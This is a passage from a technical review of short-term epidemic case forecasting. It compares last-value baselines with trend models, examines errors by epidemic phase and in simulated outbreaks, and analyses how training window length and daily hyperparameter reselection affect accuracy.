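| 14 days | 4.06 | 2.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With 200 cases at the origin, the trend method forecasts 403 cases in two weeks. If growth continues, that forecast is correct and the last value is about half the true count. If cases start to fall at the origin instead, the true count is 99 and the last value is much closer than the trend forecast. In a test containing only these two situations, the trend method has the smaller average absolute error if fewer than half of the origins are turning points. With squared errors on the log scale, the threshold is a quarter.

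A real turning point also affects the forecasts made on the days around it. With noise-free data, a straight line fitted to the last 14 log counts and extrapolated 14 days ahead overshoots on both sides of a peak. Shortly before the peak, it overshoots because the day it predicts lies beyond the peak. Shortly after, it overshoots because its training window still contains days of growth. On the log scale, the last-value baseline has the smaller error at all 18 consecutive origins from 10 days before the peak to 7 days after it. The same happens at a trough, except that the line undershoots.

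If growth alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, the line has a smaller average error on the log scale than the last-value forecast only when turning points are more than about 36 days apart. Many real waves last longer than that, but real counts are noisy, and independent noise adds nearly twice as much variance to the line's 14-day forecast as to the last-value forecast. Real growth is also seldom steady between turning points, so the true threshold could be quite different.

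The baseline can therefore rank first in a six-week test around a peak, while the line ranks first in a six-week test during a steady rise. Both results would be correct for the days tested. To interpret either, a reader needs to know how many forecast origins were within about two weeks of a turning point.

### US case forecasts by epidemic phase

In the largest test of this idea, Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases, which 24 teams made one to four weeks ahead between July 2020 and December 2021. More than nine million of these were for individual counties. The baseline model repeated the latest weekly count and based its uncertainty on its past errors.

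Each state's epidemic was divided into phases using estimates of the effective reproduction number $R_t$. A week was "increasing" if $R_t$ had a 90% probability of being above 1, and "decreasing" if it had a 90% probability of being below 1. Weeks between an increase and a decrease were peaks, and weeks between a decrease and an increase were nadirs, or troughs. Each forecast was assigned the phase of the week it predicted, so a forecast made during growth could count towards a peak.

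The main score was the *weighted interval score*, which approximates the CRPS using a forecast's median and prediction intervals. Only seven models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 of 22 beat it nationally. Most models scored worst in increasing weeks and second worst in decreasing weeks.

These results partly fit the example. Forecasts were generally too high in decreasing weeks, and forecasts of a clear rise were most common for peak weeks, when the rise was already ending. But forecasts for increasing weeks were generally too low, which would not have happened if the teams had simply extended steady growth. Many models predicted that cases would rise, but not how fast.

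The baseline also did better than the example suggests. It beat most teams in weeks when cases were rising or falling, even though a flat forecast is bound to be wrong in those weeks. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals. The example compares only single-number forecasts, so it leaves out how well a model's stated uncertainty matched its actual errors, which was a large part of what these scores measured.

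A 95% prediction interval should contain the eventual count 95% of the time, but for most teams coverage fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. After repeated failures of this kind, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the eventual count fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon.

Only some of this applies to horizons of up to 14 days. The results by phase probably make short-horizon forecasts look worse than they were, because they combine forecasts from one to four weeks ahead, and the four-week forecasts were less reliable than the one-week forecasts. The interval failures do apply. In November 2020, the 95% intervals of the hub's combined forecast contained fewer than half of the state and territory counts even one week ahead. The last set of forecasts in December 2021 failed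 at one and two weeks as well as at longer horizons. During the January 2021 decline, the national count stayed inside the one-week interval and fell outside only the intervals for longer horizons.

Weekly totals also hide the weekday patterns that affect daily forecasts. Lopez and colleagues repeated the phase analysis without weeks whose counts later changed, and again without weeks containing outliers, and the results were much the same. This suggests that, at the weekly scale, changing growth rather than faulty data caused most of the forecasting difficulty.

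Test dates also affect the results for the best model in Lopez and colleagues' evaluation, LNQ-ens1. It led on most measures and was the only model whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every geographic scale. But its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave and the wave that followed. Lopez and colleagues adjusted the relative scores for missing forecasts, but this does not correct the interval results, which exclude those two waves.

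An earlier study comes closer to daily refitting at short horizons. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) forecast the seven-day average of cases in 306 US hospital regions from June to December 2020. They refit autoregressive models every day on the latest 21 days of data, to allow for possible non-stationarity, and used only the versions of the data available at the time. At best, the models scored about 20% better than a flat baseline, and the gain shrank to about 10% for forecasts 21 days ahead.

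Even with daily refitting on a short window, the models did worse when cases were rising quickly, which McDonald and colleagues defined as an increase of at least 25% in a week, or about 0.03 a day on the log scale. The median forecasts tended to be too low in upswings and too high in downswings.

### How much one wave can show

Errors from neighbouring origins overlap, so a large number of forecasts does not by itself solve the problem. In the noise-free example, the 18 errors from origins around the peak all come from a single peak, so they are weak evidence of how the model will perform at the next one.

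Adding more places helps less than one might expect, because waves often arrive in many places together. Lopez and colleagues found that the hub's combined forecast tended to have similar overall scores in neighbouring states (a Moran's I of 0.36, where a value near zero would mean no geographic pattern). Those scores are averages over the whole test period, so they are only indirect evidence that the errors coincided. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors in any two of 50 states have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.3. The number of independent states that would give an equally precise average error is

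$$\frac{50}{1 + 49\rho} \approx 3.2.$$

Even with an unlimited number of states, the effective number of independent states could not exceed $1/\rho$, or about 3.3. Omicron is an extreme case, since forecasts failed in most states in December 2021 largely because of one unforeseen variant.

Separate outbreaks are more informative, but there are rarely enough of them. *A real-time forecasting framework for emerging infectious diseases affecting animal populations* compares a model with a last-value benchmark in four clusters of equine influenza in Australia. The model outperformed the benchmark at almost all lead times in the smallest cluster, but in another cluster the benchmark outperformed the model at every lead time beyond zero. The averages come from only three forecast dates, so the differences could easily be due to timing. Panja and colleagues address the shortage by collecting real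 datasets with varied disease dynamics, but datasets from the same pandemic would not count as separate outbreaks.

### Testing on simulated outbreaks

Researchers can simulate as many outbreaks as they want. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2025) proposed testing forecasts on simulated outbreaks, partly because forecasts for places with similar transmission are not independent. They used the program CovaSim to simulate infections among one million individual people.

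To make the simulated outbreaks as different as possible, the researchers searched 13 disease settings for the four that changed the hospital curve most, then halved, kept or doubled each one. They ran each of the 81 resulting combinations with four patterns of mobility over time: constant, seasonal, with lockdowns, and copied from Swedish data. This produced 324 outbreaks of 300 days each. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of patients in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, for a total of 4,860 test points.

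Every model was both best and worst at some point, and the rankings depended strongly on transmission. For 14-day forecasts, a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts from past hospitalisations, infections and mobility, had an average rank of 2.6 out of 14 when the reproduction number $R$ was between 1.2 and 3, but this worsened to 6.3 when $R$ was between 0.5 and 0.8. A transmission model that used mobility data was the best when $R$ was below 0.5, but seven models beat it when $R$ was between 1.2 and 3.

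All the transmission-based models ranked better at 14 days than at 7, while VAR, ARIMA and the two other autoregressions ranked worse. This is much stronger evidence than a single wave could provide that rankings depend on phase and horizon.

The baseline ranked last or nearly last on average, unlike in the US results. One likely reason is that it repeated the average of the previous seven days, which lags behind the latest value when numbers are rising or falling. Another is that the simulated hospital data had no delays or reporting errors, which made the task easier for the more complex models than it would be in practice.

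Some of the transmission models may have had an unfair advantage, because Béchade and colleagues fixed recovery rates in several of them at values in line with CovaSim's averages. A forecaster facing a new disease would not know these rates so well. More generally, all 324 outbreaks came from one simulator, and a model that resembles the simulator is likely to do better on simulated data than on real data.

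The outbreaks are also less varied than one might expect from their number. They share four mobility patterns, so 81 of them have the same lockdown schedule. The researchers' choice of scenarios also affected how much of the test consisted of growth, decline and turning points. The results within each phase are therefore more useful than the overall ranking, which could change with a different mix of scenarios.

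Béchade and colleagues also tested two of the models and two combined forecasts on Swedish hospital data from 2020, seven days ahead. The combined forecast that changed its weights with the current reproduction number scored 73.8, and the one that took the median of all the models scored 77.4, where lower is better. Both beat the two individual models. This agrees with the simulations, but it covers only one country in one year and does not test the full ranking of 14 models.

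A newer simulator adds much of the missing reporting process. Dudlev, Magdaleno and Eisenberg (2026), in *Reservoir*, released 500,000 simulated outbreaks, each with both the true infections and the cases an authority would have reported. The transmission rate can change up to four times by default. The simulator can add under-reporting, weekday effects, laboratory batch noise and reporting delays independently. A researcher could, for example, run the same forecasting routine with and without weekday effects to measure how much of its error they cause.

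Dudlev and colleagues acknowledge that people in the simulations do not become more cautious as risk rises, although restrictions can start automatically when infections pass a threshold. Caution can help end a wave, so leaving it out may make turning points less realistic. The simulated weekday effects also seem to follow the same averages throughout an outbreak, whereas those in Germany and the EU changed. Each simulation contains only one version of the reported series, so testing how later corrections affect forecasts would still require archives of real data or an extra simulation step.

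## How much past data to train on

The best window length depends on how noisy the counts are and how quickly growth is changing at the time. A window of only a few counts is too short to average out the noise, so the model will fit noise as growth. But when growth keeps changing, the oldest counts in a long window can make the forecast worse because they reflect growth rates that no longer hold.

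### Noise against outdated growth

Both errors are easy to calculate for a straight line fitted to log counts. Suppose each log count has independent noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.1, so that a typical count is about 10% off the underlying curve. With a window of $w$ days, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is

$$\mathrm{SE}(b) = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{12}{w(w^2-1)}}.$$

This gives a standard error of 0.019 a day for a 7-day window, 0.0066 for 14 days and 0.0023 for 28 days, so doubling the window cuts the standard error by almost two-thirds. If cases are growing by 5% a day, a 7-day window will often give an estimate anywhere between 3% and 7%.

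Now suppose that a week ago growth changed from +5% to −5% a day, so the seven newest counts all come from the decline. The 7-day window gives the right slope on average. The 14-day slope reflects only half the change, so on average it shows no growth. The 28-day slope reflects only 16% of the change and shows cases still rising by about 3.4% a day.

A forecast $h$ days ahead also depends on the fitted level. If $B_h$ is the bias that the old growth causes in the forecast, the mean squared error on the log scale is

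$$B_h^2 + \sigma^2\left[\frac{1}{w} + \frac{12\left(h + \frac{w-1}{2}\right)^2}{w(w^2-1)}\right].$$

The table gives the square root of this for 14-day forecasts. It leaves out the noise in the future count itself, which is the same for every window.

| Window | Error from noise | Bias a week after the turn | Total error, steady growth | Total error, a week after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
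| 14 days | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 28 days | 0.07 | 1.53 | 0.07 | 1.53 |

During steady growth, the 28-day window is clearly best, with a typical error of about 7%. A week after the turn to decline, its forecasts are more than four times too high, while the 7-day window's forecasts are no worse than before. In this example, the 7-day window has the smallest error for the first 10 days of the decline, the 14-day window from day 11 to day 24, and the 28-day window after that. No window length helps with a forecast made just before a turn.

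Errors after a turning point are large enough to dominate the average over a whole wave. If growth alternates between 5% and −5% and the noise is 0.1, the 7-day window has a lower mean squared error than the 14-day window unless turning points are more than about 82 days apart. Raising the noise to 0.15 lowers that threshold to about 37 days.

Weekly reporting patterns also distort growth estimates more in short windows. Suppose weekend counts are 20% below weekday ones and the forecaster fits the line on a Sunday. The weekend dip lowers the estimated growth rate by 0.040 a day in a 7-day window, 0.010 in a 14-day window and 0.002 in a 28-day window. With the 7-day window, 5% daily growth would be estimated as 1%. The forecaster can estimate the weekday pattern and remove it, but that takes more than one week of data.

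### Rolling, expanding and weighted windows

Once a rolling window has moved past a turn, data from before the turn no longer affect the fit, whereas an expanding window always includes them. With 60 days of data, an expanding window would estimate steady growth with a standard error of only 0.0007, but a week after a turn its estimated slope would have made only 4% of the change to the new growth rate. An expanding window therefore suits quantities that stay constant, which may sometimes include the weekday pattern but rarely include the growth rate.

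*Exponential weighting* keeps all the data but gives a count that is $a$ days old a weight of $\lambda^a$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. In the example, a line fitted with $\lambda = 0.77$ has the same standard error for its slope as the 14-day rolling window, but it responds slightly sooner to a turn. After three days of decline, its slope still misses 82% of the change, compared with 88% for the rolling window. After seven days, the figures are 46% and 50%. After 14 days, the rolling window's slope reflects the whole change, while the weighted line's slope still misses 12%.

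So the two methods perform similarly when their noise is equal, and the forecaster still has to choose $\lambda$. Weighting also gives more weight to the newest counts, which are often incomplete. *Short-Term Covid-19 Forecast for Latecomers* (2020) combines the two methods. It uses a 28-day rolling window but repeats the last observation four times, and the ones just before it fewer times, to give the newest days more weight.

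### Why data from before a break can help

It might seem best to find the latest break in the series and discard everything before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, showed that this is often wrong. They studied a regression whose coefficients change at one point, and split the expected squared error of the next forecast into three parts:

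$$\sigma_2^2\,(1 + B + E).$$

Here $\sigma_2^2$ is the variance of the noise after the break. $B$ is the squared bias from using older data, and $E$ is the error from estimating the coefficients with limited data. $B$ and $E$ are relative to the noise variance. Adding data from before the break raises $B$ but can lower $E$. The best share of older data is larger when the break is small, when noise increased at the break, and when few observations have arrived since. The result assumes no further break occurs before the day being forecast.

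The straight-line example shows the same effect. A week after the turn, a window of only the seven days of decline has an error of 0.32 at 14 days ahead. Adding one day from before the turn reduces the error to 0.28, while adding two gives 0.31 and adding three gives 0.41. Four days after the turn, one extra day helps more, cutting the error from 0.70 to 0.53. This example is favourable to adding older data because counts just before a peak still lie close to the new line. After a sudden jump in reported cases, even one older count could be far from the new line.

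A forecaster does not know when the break happened or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann compared several ways of dealing with this on simulated series of 100 observations, running each experiment 5,000 times. In their form of *cross-validation*, they tried different starting dates for the window and kept the one that had best predicted the last 25 observations. They also tried *pooling*, which averages the forecasts from all the starting dates.

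In one experiment, the coefficient linking each value to the previous one fell from 0.9 to 0.7 halfway through the series. Compared with using all the data, cross-validation cut the mean squared error by 38% and pooling by 33%. Estimating the break date and using only later data cut it by 37%. When the break came only 25 observations before the end, the reductions were 18.5% for cross-validation, 27% for pooling and 35% for estimating the break date. Cross-validation did worst because it used the last 25 observations for testing and at least 10 more for fitting, so every available window included data from before the break. With no break at all, cross-validation and pooling were each about 3% worse than using all the data.

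Directly calculating the best amount of older data to use usually worked slightly worse than discarding all data from before the estimated break, because the estimates of the break's date and size were too inaccurate. Pesaran and Timmermann's theory therefore gives a good reason not to make windows too short, but not a reliable way to find the best length.

Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, proposed keeping every observation but giving each stretch between breaks its own weight, which reduced the error in their simulations. Hännikäinen (2016), in *Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions*, used simulations and US data on output and inflation, and found that when data are revised, an expanding window is often the most accurate choice after a recent break. This result may not carry over to daily case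 counts, because the latest counts are severe undercounts, unlike economic figures awaiting revision.

### When growth drifts

Growth can also change gradually, as people become more cautious or immunity builds up. *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2017) presents a method for choosing the window when a model's coefficients change smoothly. The method tries many window lengths and keeps the one whose forecast is closest to that of a reference model, which lets the coefficients drift in a straight line. The reference forecast is a substitute for the forecast from the true current coefficients, which are unknown.

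The reference model is less biased because it allows for drift, but it is also noisier. In their simulations, forecasts from ordinary rolling windows chosen by this method generally did at least as well as forecasts from models that allow for drift. Unlike Pesaran and Timmermann's theory, the method covers forecasts several steps ahead and models that use past values of the series.

Inoue and colleagues also proved that the best window grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$, where $T$ is the number of observations. With eight times as much data, the best window would be four times as long. But this assumes that the extra observations come from sampling the same gradual change more often. If the epidemic instead lasts longer and growth keeps changing at the same pace, the result doesn't imply that the window should be longer.

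Their practical version tests whether the coefficients are constant and uses all the data if it finds no change. Otherwise it searches a range of window lengths, which in one variant runs from about 32 to 86 observations when 100 are available. For daily cases, this range would exclude every window in the example above, including those that do best in the first weeks after a turn. A forecaster would have to change the range, and the theory gives little guidance on windows as short as one or two weeks.

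They tested the method on US economic data from 1984 to 2014. For output growth one quarter ahead, it often improved on a fixed window of 40 quarters, by 1.3% to 7.7%. For inflation it hardly helped at short horizons, probably because the coefficients were more stable. It also did less well during the recession of 2007–09, which they attribute to an outlier. The method may have the same problem with epidemic case counts, where outliers are common.

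### Epidemic tests of window length

Lynch and Gore (2021) made the most direct early comparison of look-back lengths in *Short-Range Forecasting of COVID-19 During Early Onset*. They forecast cumulative cases in Virginia from 7 March to 22 April 2020 for counties, health districts and the whole state. They combined look-back lengths of 1, 3, 7 and all previous days with horizons of 1, 3 and 7 days, using up to seven methods. The table shows the lowest median absolute error, in cases, that any method achieved for the state.

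| Look-back | 1 day ahead | 3 days ahead | 7 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 31.5 | 317.5 | 325.0 |
| 3 days | 17.4 | 64.9 | 206.6 |
| 7 days | 69.4 | 82.1 | 312.4 |
| All previous days | 25.1 | 32.7 | 104.9 |

A three-day look-back gave the best next-day forecasts at all three geographic levels. At longer horizons, using all previous days was best for the state and close to the three-day look-back for counties and districts. The seven-day look-back was worse than both. This is odd, because a simple trade-off between noise and outdated data would normally favour a single range of lengths.

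The test dates may explain part of it. In *Application of one-, three-, and seven-day forecasts during early onset* (2021), which describes the data and code, Lynch and Gore say they skipped a forecast when the history was too short. The seven-day look-back therefore missed the earliest days, when totals and errors were smallest. A look-back over all previous days could probably include most of them.

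Lynch and Gore describe the method behind most of the best results as a moving average that gives past totals equal weight. Such an average of a rising total is always below the latest total, so it should do worse than a forecast that repeats the latest total, yet it did much better for the state. The model they ran may have differed from this description. Either way, these results are weak evidence for a three-day window, especially for daily new cases.

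In *Spatiotemporal Dynamics, Nowcasting and Forecasting of COVID-19 in the United States*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used a nine-day training window to forecast new cases up to seven days ahead in 3,104 US counties. They chose nine days because it gave the smallest mean squared error. They report errors by horizon but not by window length, so it is unclear how much worse 7 or 14 days would have been. They also seem to have chosen the length using the same data they used to evaluate the forecasts.

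A nine-day window is less risky for Wang and colleagues than for someone forecasting a single series. They fit their model to all the counties together, so nine days provide almost 28,000 daily counts, and much of the noise averages out across counties. They used 28 days to estimate how local conditions affected the spread. In a simulation, a 14-day window also estimated most coefficients more accurately than a nine-day one, as expected because the simulated coefficients were constant.

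"Window" can mean either the number of recent days a model takes as input or the number of past examples it trains on at each update. Stylianides, Malialis and Kolios (2023) varied the two separately in *A Study of Data-driven Methods for Adaptive Forecasting of COVID-19 Cases*. They forecast daily cases in Cyprus from October 2020 to October 2022 with a neural network that they updated every day.

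For seven-day forecasts, the mean absolute error was 342 cases with 7 days of input, 378 with 14 and 351 with 30. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs with the same settings, which had standard deviations of about 39 to 48 cases. For ARIMA, 30 days of input worked best at every horizon.

The number of training examples mattered more, but the direction of its effect varied. For 14-day forecasts from raw case counts, the error fell from 524 cases with one example to 419 with 360. For seven-day forecasts from 20 summary measures, such as vaccination and school closures, it rose from 285 to 651. The network keeps what it learned in earlier updates, so training on one example is not really the same as using a one-day window. Stylianides and colleagues also varied some other settings between experiments. The best amount of data seems to depend on the model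 and its inputs as well as on the epidemic.

Recent studies still use windows of very different lengths. *A Novel Framework for Modeling Quarantinable Disease Transmission* (2025) uses a fixed 30-day window for next-day forecasts. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) uses 400-day windows for horizons of up to 14 days, with 60% of the forecast origins in each window used for training and 40% for testing. The window moves one day at a time, so neighbouring windows share 399 of their 400 days. Their results are therefore far from independent, as is the case with any daily forecast origins.

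### Averaging over windows

Instead of choosing one window each day, a forecaster can average the forecasts from several. In the straight-line example, averaging the log forecasts from the 7-, 14- and 28-day windows gives an error of 0.14 during steady growth and 0.81 a week after the turn. This is about as accurate as the 14-day window during steady growth and slightly more accurate after the turn. Averaging protects against choosing the worst window, but after a turn it is still much less accurate than the 7-day window alone.

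Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2020), in *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic*, divided each series of cumulative cases or deaths into overlapping windows and fitted a trend in each. The trend could bend on any day, but an algorithm kept only the bends that the data supported. They then averaged the fitted trends, instead of averaging forecasts, and extended the result with a separate forecasting method.

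No single window therefore determines the trend, though the forecaster still has to choose the width of the overlapping windows. Castle and colleagues also published a second forecast that averaged results from the four most recent origins, then shifted the average to match the latest count. A large gap between the two forecasts could indicate a sudden change. When cumulative counts began to slow, they based part of the forecast on only the last eight days of the trend, so averaging did not remove the need for a short window near a peak.

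They compared 104 of their weekly forecasts of deaths with those from epidemiological models at Imperial College London. For weeks ending by 4 April 2020, their mean absolute percentage error was 41%, compared with 75% for Imperial. The errors were 31% and 91% in the following week, and 27% and 33% in the week ending 25 April. The two sets of forecasts came from entirely different kinds of model, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from averaging over windows.

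## Choosing hyperparameters again every day

After a turning point, the best window for a 14-day forecast can shrink from 28 days to 7 and grow back within a month. A forecaster could therefore choose the window and the model's other settings again each morning, using whichever would have forecast best in the recent past. But the recent past contains few days to check against, and long-horizon forecasts are already old by the time they can be checked.

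### Twelve countries in spring 2020

Javid and colleagues made the strongest claim for reselecting hyperparameters daily. They forecast cumulative confirmed cases in 12 countries, using Johns Hopkins University data from each country's first case. They reported results for data up to 4 May 2020 and repeated the forecasts on 12 and 20 May. They forecast 1, 3 and 7 days ahead in the first two rounds, and 1, 7 and 14 days ahead in the last.

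One of their two models is a cubic polynomial in the day number, fitted to the last $w$ days and extended to the target day:

$$\hat{y}_{n+h} = p_0 + p_1(n+h) + p_2(n+h)^2 + p_3(n+h)^3.$$

The other model is an *extreme learning machine* (ELM), a small neural network with a single hidden layer. It takes the last $w$ counts as a vector $\mathbf{x}$, multiplies them by a matrix $W$ of random numbers, and replaces any negative results with zero. This gives $m$ hidden values, $\mathbf{z} = \max(0, W\mathbf{x})$. The forecast is a weighted sum of these values, $\mathbf{o}^\top\mathbf{z}$.

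The random numbers never change, so training only has to find the output weights $\mathbf{o}$. It does this by *ridge regression*, which minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t_i - \mathbf{o}^\top\mathbf{z}_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{o}\rVert^2.$$

Here $t_i$ is the count $h$ days after the end of the $i$-th input, and $N$ is the number of training examples. The first term measures how badly the network fits those examples. The second is the regularization penalty, and a higher $\lambda$ makes it stronger. If the columns of $Z$ are the hidden values for each example, the solution is

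$$\mathbf{o} = \left(ZZ^\top + \lambda I\right)^{-1}Z\mathbf{t},$$

so a computer can train the network in one step. Javid and colleagues chose the ELM because a larger network would overfit the few examples that one country provides. Successive stretches of a slowly rising total look much alike, so most hidden values probably stay either at zero or above it from one day to the next. In that case the network behaves much like a linear autoregression.

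The symbol $w$ is the training window in the cubic model, but in the ELM it is the number of past counts the network takes as input. The ELM's training examples apparently go back to the start of the series.

Javid and colleagues used cross-validation to choose $w$ for the cubic and $w$, $m$ and $\lambda$ for the ELM. They tested two versions of each model over 31 days, one with fixed settings chosen without the test data and one with settings chosen again every day. They measured error as a percentage of the true cumulative count and averaged the ELM's errors over 100 draws of the random numbers.

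The table gives the average errors of the ELM with hyperparameters reselected daily, over the last 10 days of each data set. The dates show when each data set ended.

| Country | 1 day, 20 May | 3 days, 12 May | 7 days, 4 May | 7 days, 12 May | 7 days, 20 May | 14 days, 20 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Denmark | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
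| Finland | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Norway | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| France | 0.2% | 1.4% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 19.4% |
| Italy | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Spain | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| UK | 0.2% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| China | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| India | 0.5% | 3.4% | 8.8% | 10.9% | 2.9% | 33.9% |
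| Iran | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
| USA | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.2% | 11.3% |

Javid and colleagues found that the ELM with hyperparameters reselected daily was typically the most accurate of the four methods, especially at longer horizons. They concluded that this daily updating is "of paramount importance" for stable predictions, but acknowledged that the method failed to give accurate 14-day forecasts for several countries, including France and India.

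The average seven-day error across the 12 countries fell from 4.2% to 1.4% between the first and last rounds. Javid and colleagues attribute such improvements to the growing amount of training data. But percentage errors on a cumulative count tend to shrink anyway as the total grows, and the same forecasts look much worse when scored on new cases.

### Other explanations for the gain

The error tables cover only the ELM whose hyperparameters were reselected daily. The comparison with fixed settings appears only in charts. It is hard to interpret because the paper does not report how many validation days were used for each choice, whether those days came after the training data, or which settings were available.

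It is also unclear whether the ELM with fixed settings was refit each day. If it was not, some of the gain from "daily updating" came from refitting. The procedure for the cubic is clearer, because the paper describes fitting it to the latest $w$ days at every origin.

For the ELM, three settings changed together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of $w$. The penalty may also have needed reselecting for a reason unrelated to the epidemic. If the counts in the ridge formula grow tenfold, the same $\lambda$ has a hundredth of its former effect relative to the squared errors. The paper's abstract mentions a logarithmic scale, which would largely avoid this, but its equations use the counts themselves. If the model was fitted to raw counts, daily reselection may have worked partly by raising $\lambda$ as the totals rose.

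The fixed settings were also a weak baseline. For the first round, Javid and colleagues had to choose them from data up to about 3 April. Denmark, whose first case came in late February, had about 37 days of data by then. With seven past counts as inputs, that gives 24 examples for training and validating a seven-day forecast. A poor choice would then have lasted the whole month. Choosing new settings just once, two weeks later, might have brought most of the improvement, but the study did not test one-off or weekly reselection.

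It also didn't include a last-value baseline. China's total was barely rising by then, so repeating the latest figure would also have given an error close to zero. In Sweden, a forecast that repeated the 11 May total would have been 13% too low by 19 May, and the ELM clearly did better. A forecast that repeated the latest number of *new* cases would have been a harder test.

The three rounds add little independent evidence because their 31-day tests overlap. The first and last tests share about 15 days, and all three together span only about 47. In most of the countries that whole span falls within a single wave, so the results cannot show whether daily reselection would also have helped in the next wave.

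### How reselection can make forecasts worse

The lowest validation error among several settings is often partly due to luck. Suppose ten settings all have a true average error of 10%, and their measured averages over a short validation period vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of the ten will show an error of about 6.9% on average, but its next forecasts will be no better than the others'. Real settings make similar errors on the same days, which reduces the effect, but trying more settings increases it.

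Tuning can also pick a worse setting by chance. Suppose two settings have true errors of 10% and 12%, and the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of 4 points. Tuning would then pick the worse setting 31% of the time, or 16% of the time with four times as much independent validation data.

This *selection noise* affects a single choice just as much as a daily one. But a forecaster who chooses only once may be stuck for a month with a bad setting that daily reselection would have given more chances to replace. Daily reselection could therefore look more consistent than a single early choice even if the best setting never changed. A fairer comparison would be with a fixed setting chosen on a long stretch of data, perhaps from earlier waves or other countries.

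Another problem at a 14-day horizon is that even the newest validation forecast is two weeks old. In the earlier example, a straight line was fitted to log counts as 5% daily growth turned into a 5% daily decline. Each day, the forecaster now chooses a window of 7, 14 or 28 days based on the squared errors of 14-day forecasts over the last 14 days. The table compares the truly best window with the one that has the lowest expected validation error, by days since the start of the decline.

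| Window | Smallest error for a new forecast | Lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Days 1 to 10 | Days 17 to 34 |
| 14 days | Days 11 to 24 | Day 16, then days 35 to 48 |
| 28 days | From day 25 | Up to day 15, then from day 49 |

For the first 14 days of the decline, every validation forecast started before the turn. In those forecasts, all three windows overshoot equally on average, and the 28-day window scores best because it has the least noise. But it is the worst of the three for a new forecast. By the time the 7-day window scores best in validation, the 14-day window is already better for new forecasts.

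Over the first four weeks of the decline, the reselecting forecaster would have a typical error of 1.04 on the log scale. Keeping the 28-day window throughout would be barely worse, at 1.06, while a fixed 14-day window would give 0.66. In this example the best window does change, as Javid and colleagues argued, but reselection responds too late to help much.

Near-equal validation scores can also make the forecasts unstable. A week into the decline, the 14-day and 28-day windows have expected validation errors of 0.32 and 0.29, close enough for noise to reverse their order, but their two-week-ahead forecasts differ by a factor of almost two. If the selected window changes overnight, the forecast can nearly halve or double although the epidemic has hardly changed.

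Near ties like this are probably common. *On the disagreement of forecasting model selection criteria* compared criteria for choosing among exponential smoothing models, which forecast from weighted averages of past data, and found that popular ones often selected different models.

The delay is shorter for a one-day forecast because yesterday's forecast can be checked today. Daily reselection should therefore help most at short horizons, but Javid and colleagues reported the clearest gains at longer ones. Perhaps growth in many of the countries they studied was slowing gradually, so settings that had worked two weeks earlier were still suitable. Unequal refitting could also have produced the pattern.

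Settings still matter. For seven-day case forecasts, *Empirical Quantitative Analysis of COVID-19 Forecasting Models* (2021) found that tuning hyperparameters improved an accuracy score by 15.7% over an average setting. Choosing a better model improved it by 27.4%, and choosing a better length of training series by 22.0%. At 28 days, the gain from tuning fell to 10.3%. These figures show that a good setting beats an average one, but not whether the good setting changes from day to day.

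Finding a good setting in advance is harder. *Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (2026) used expanding-window cross-validation to choose an interval length and the number of parameters allowed to vary over time. For every data set, another combination would have forecast better. This is partly inevitable, because with enough combinations, one will nearly always beat the chosen one.

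### The SIkJα forecasts

A group at the University of Southern California faced the same choice in a model that it used throughout the pandemic. In SIkJα, new cases depend on the cases reported in each of the last $k$ blocks of $J$ days. If $C_t$ is the cumulative count, the basic form is

$$C_{t+1} - C_t = s_t\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\left(C_{t-(i-1)J} - C_{t-iJ}\right),$$

where $s_t$ is the share of people who can still catch the disease. The forecaster estimates the rates $\beta_i$ by linear regression with exponential weighting, where $\alpha$ is the factor by which a count's weight shrinks each day. The hyperparameters are $k$, $J$ and $\alpha$.

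Srivastava and Prasanna (2020), in *Learning to Forecast and Forecasting to Learn from the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared two ways of choosing hyperparameters in April 2020. The "fixed" scheme used one set of values for all regions, and the "variable" scheme chose a separate set for each. The table gives the root mean squared error (RMSE) in cases and the mean percentage error over a three-day test.

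| Settings | US states | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each region | 333 cases, 6.8% | 463 cases, 13.6% |
| Shared by all regions | 342 cases, 6.6% | 456 cases, 11.2% |
| Average of the two forecasts | 316 cases, 5.9% | 356 cases, 11.4% |

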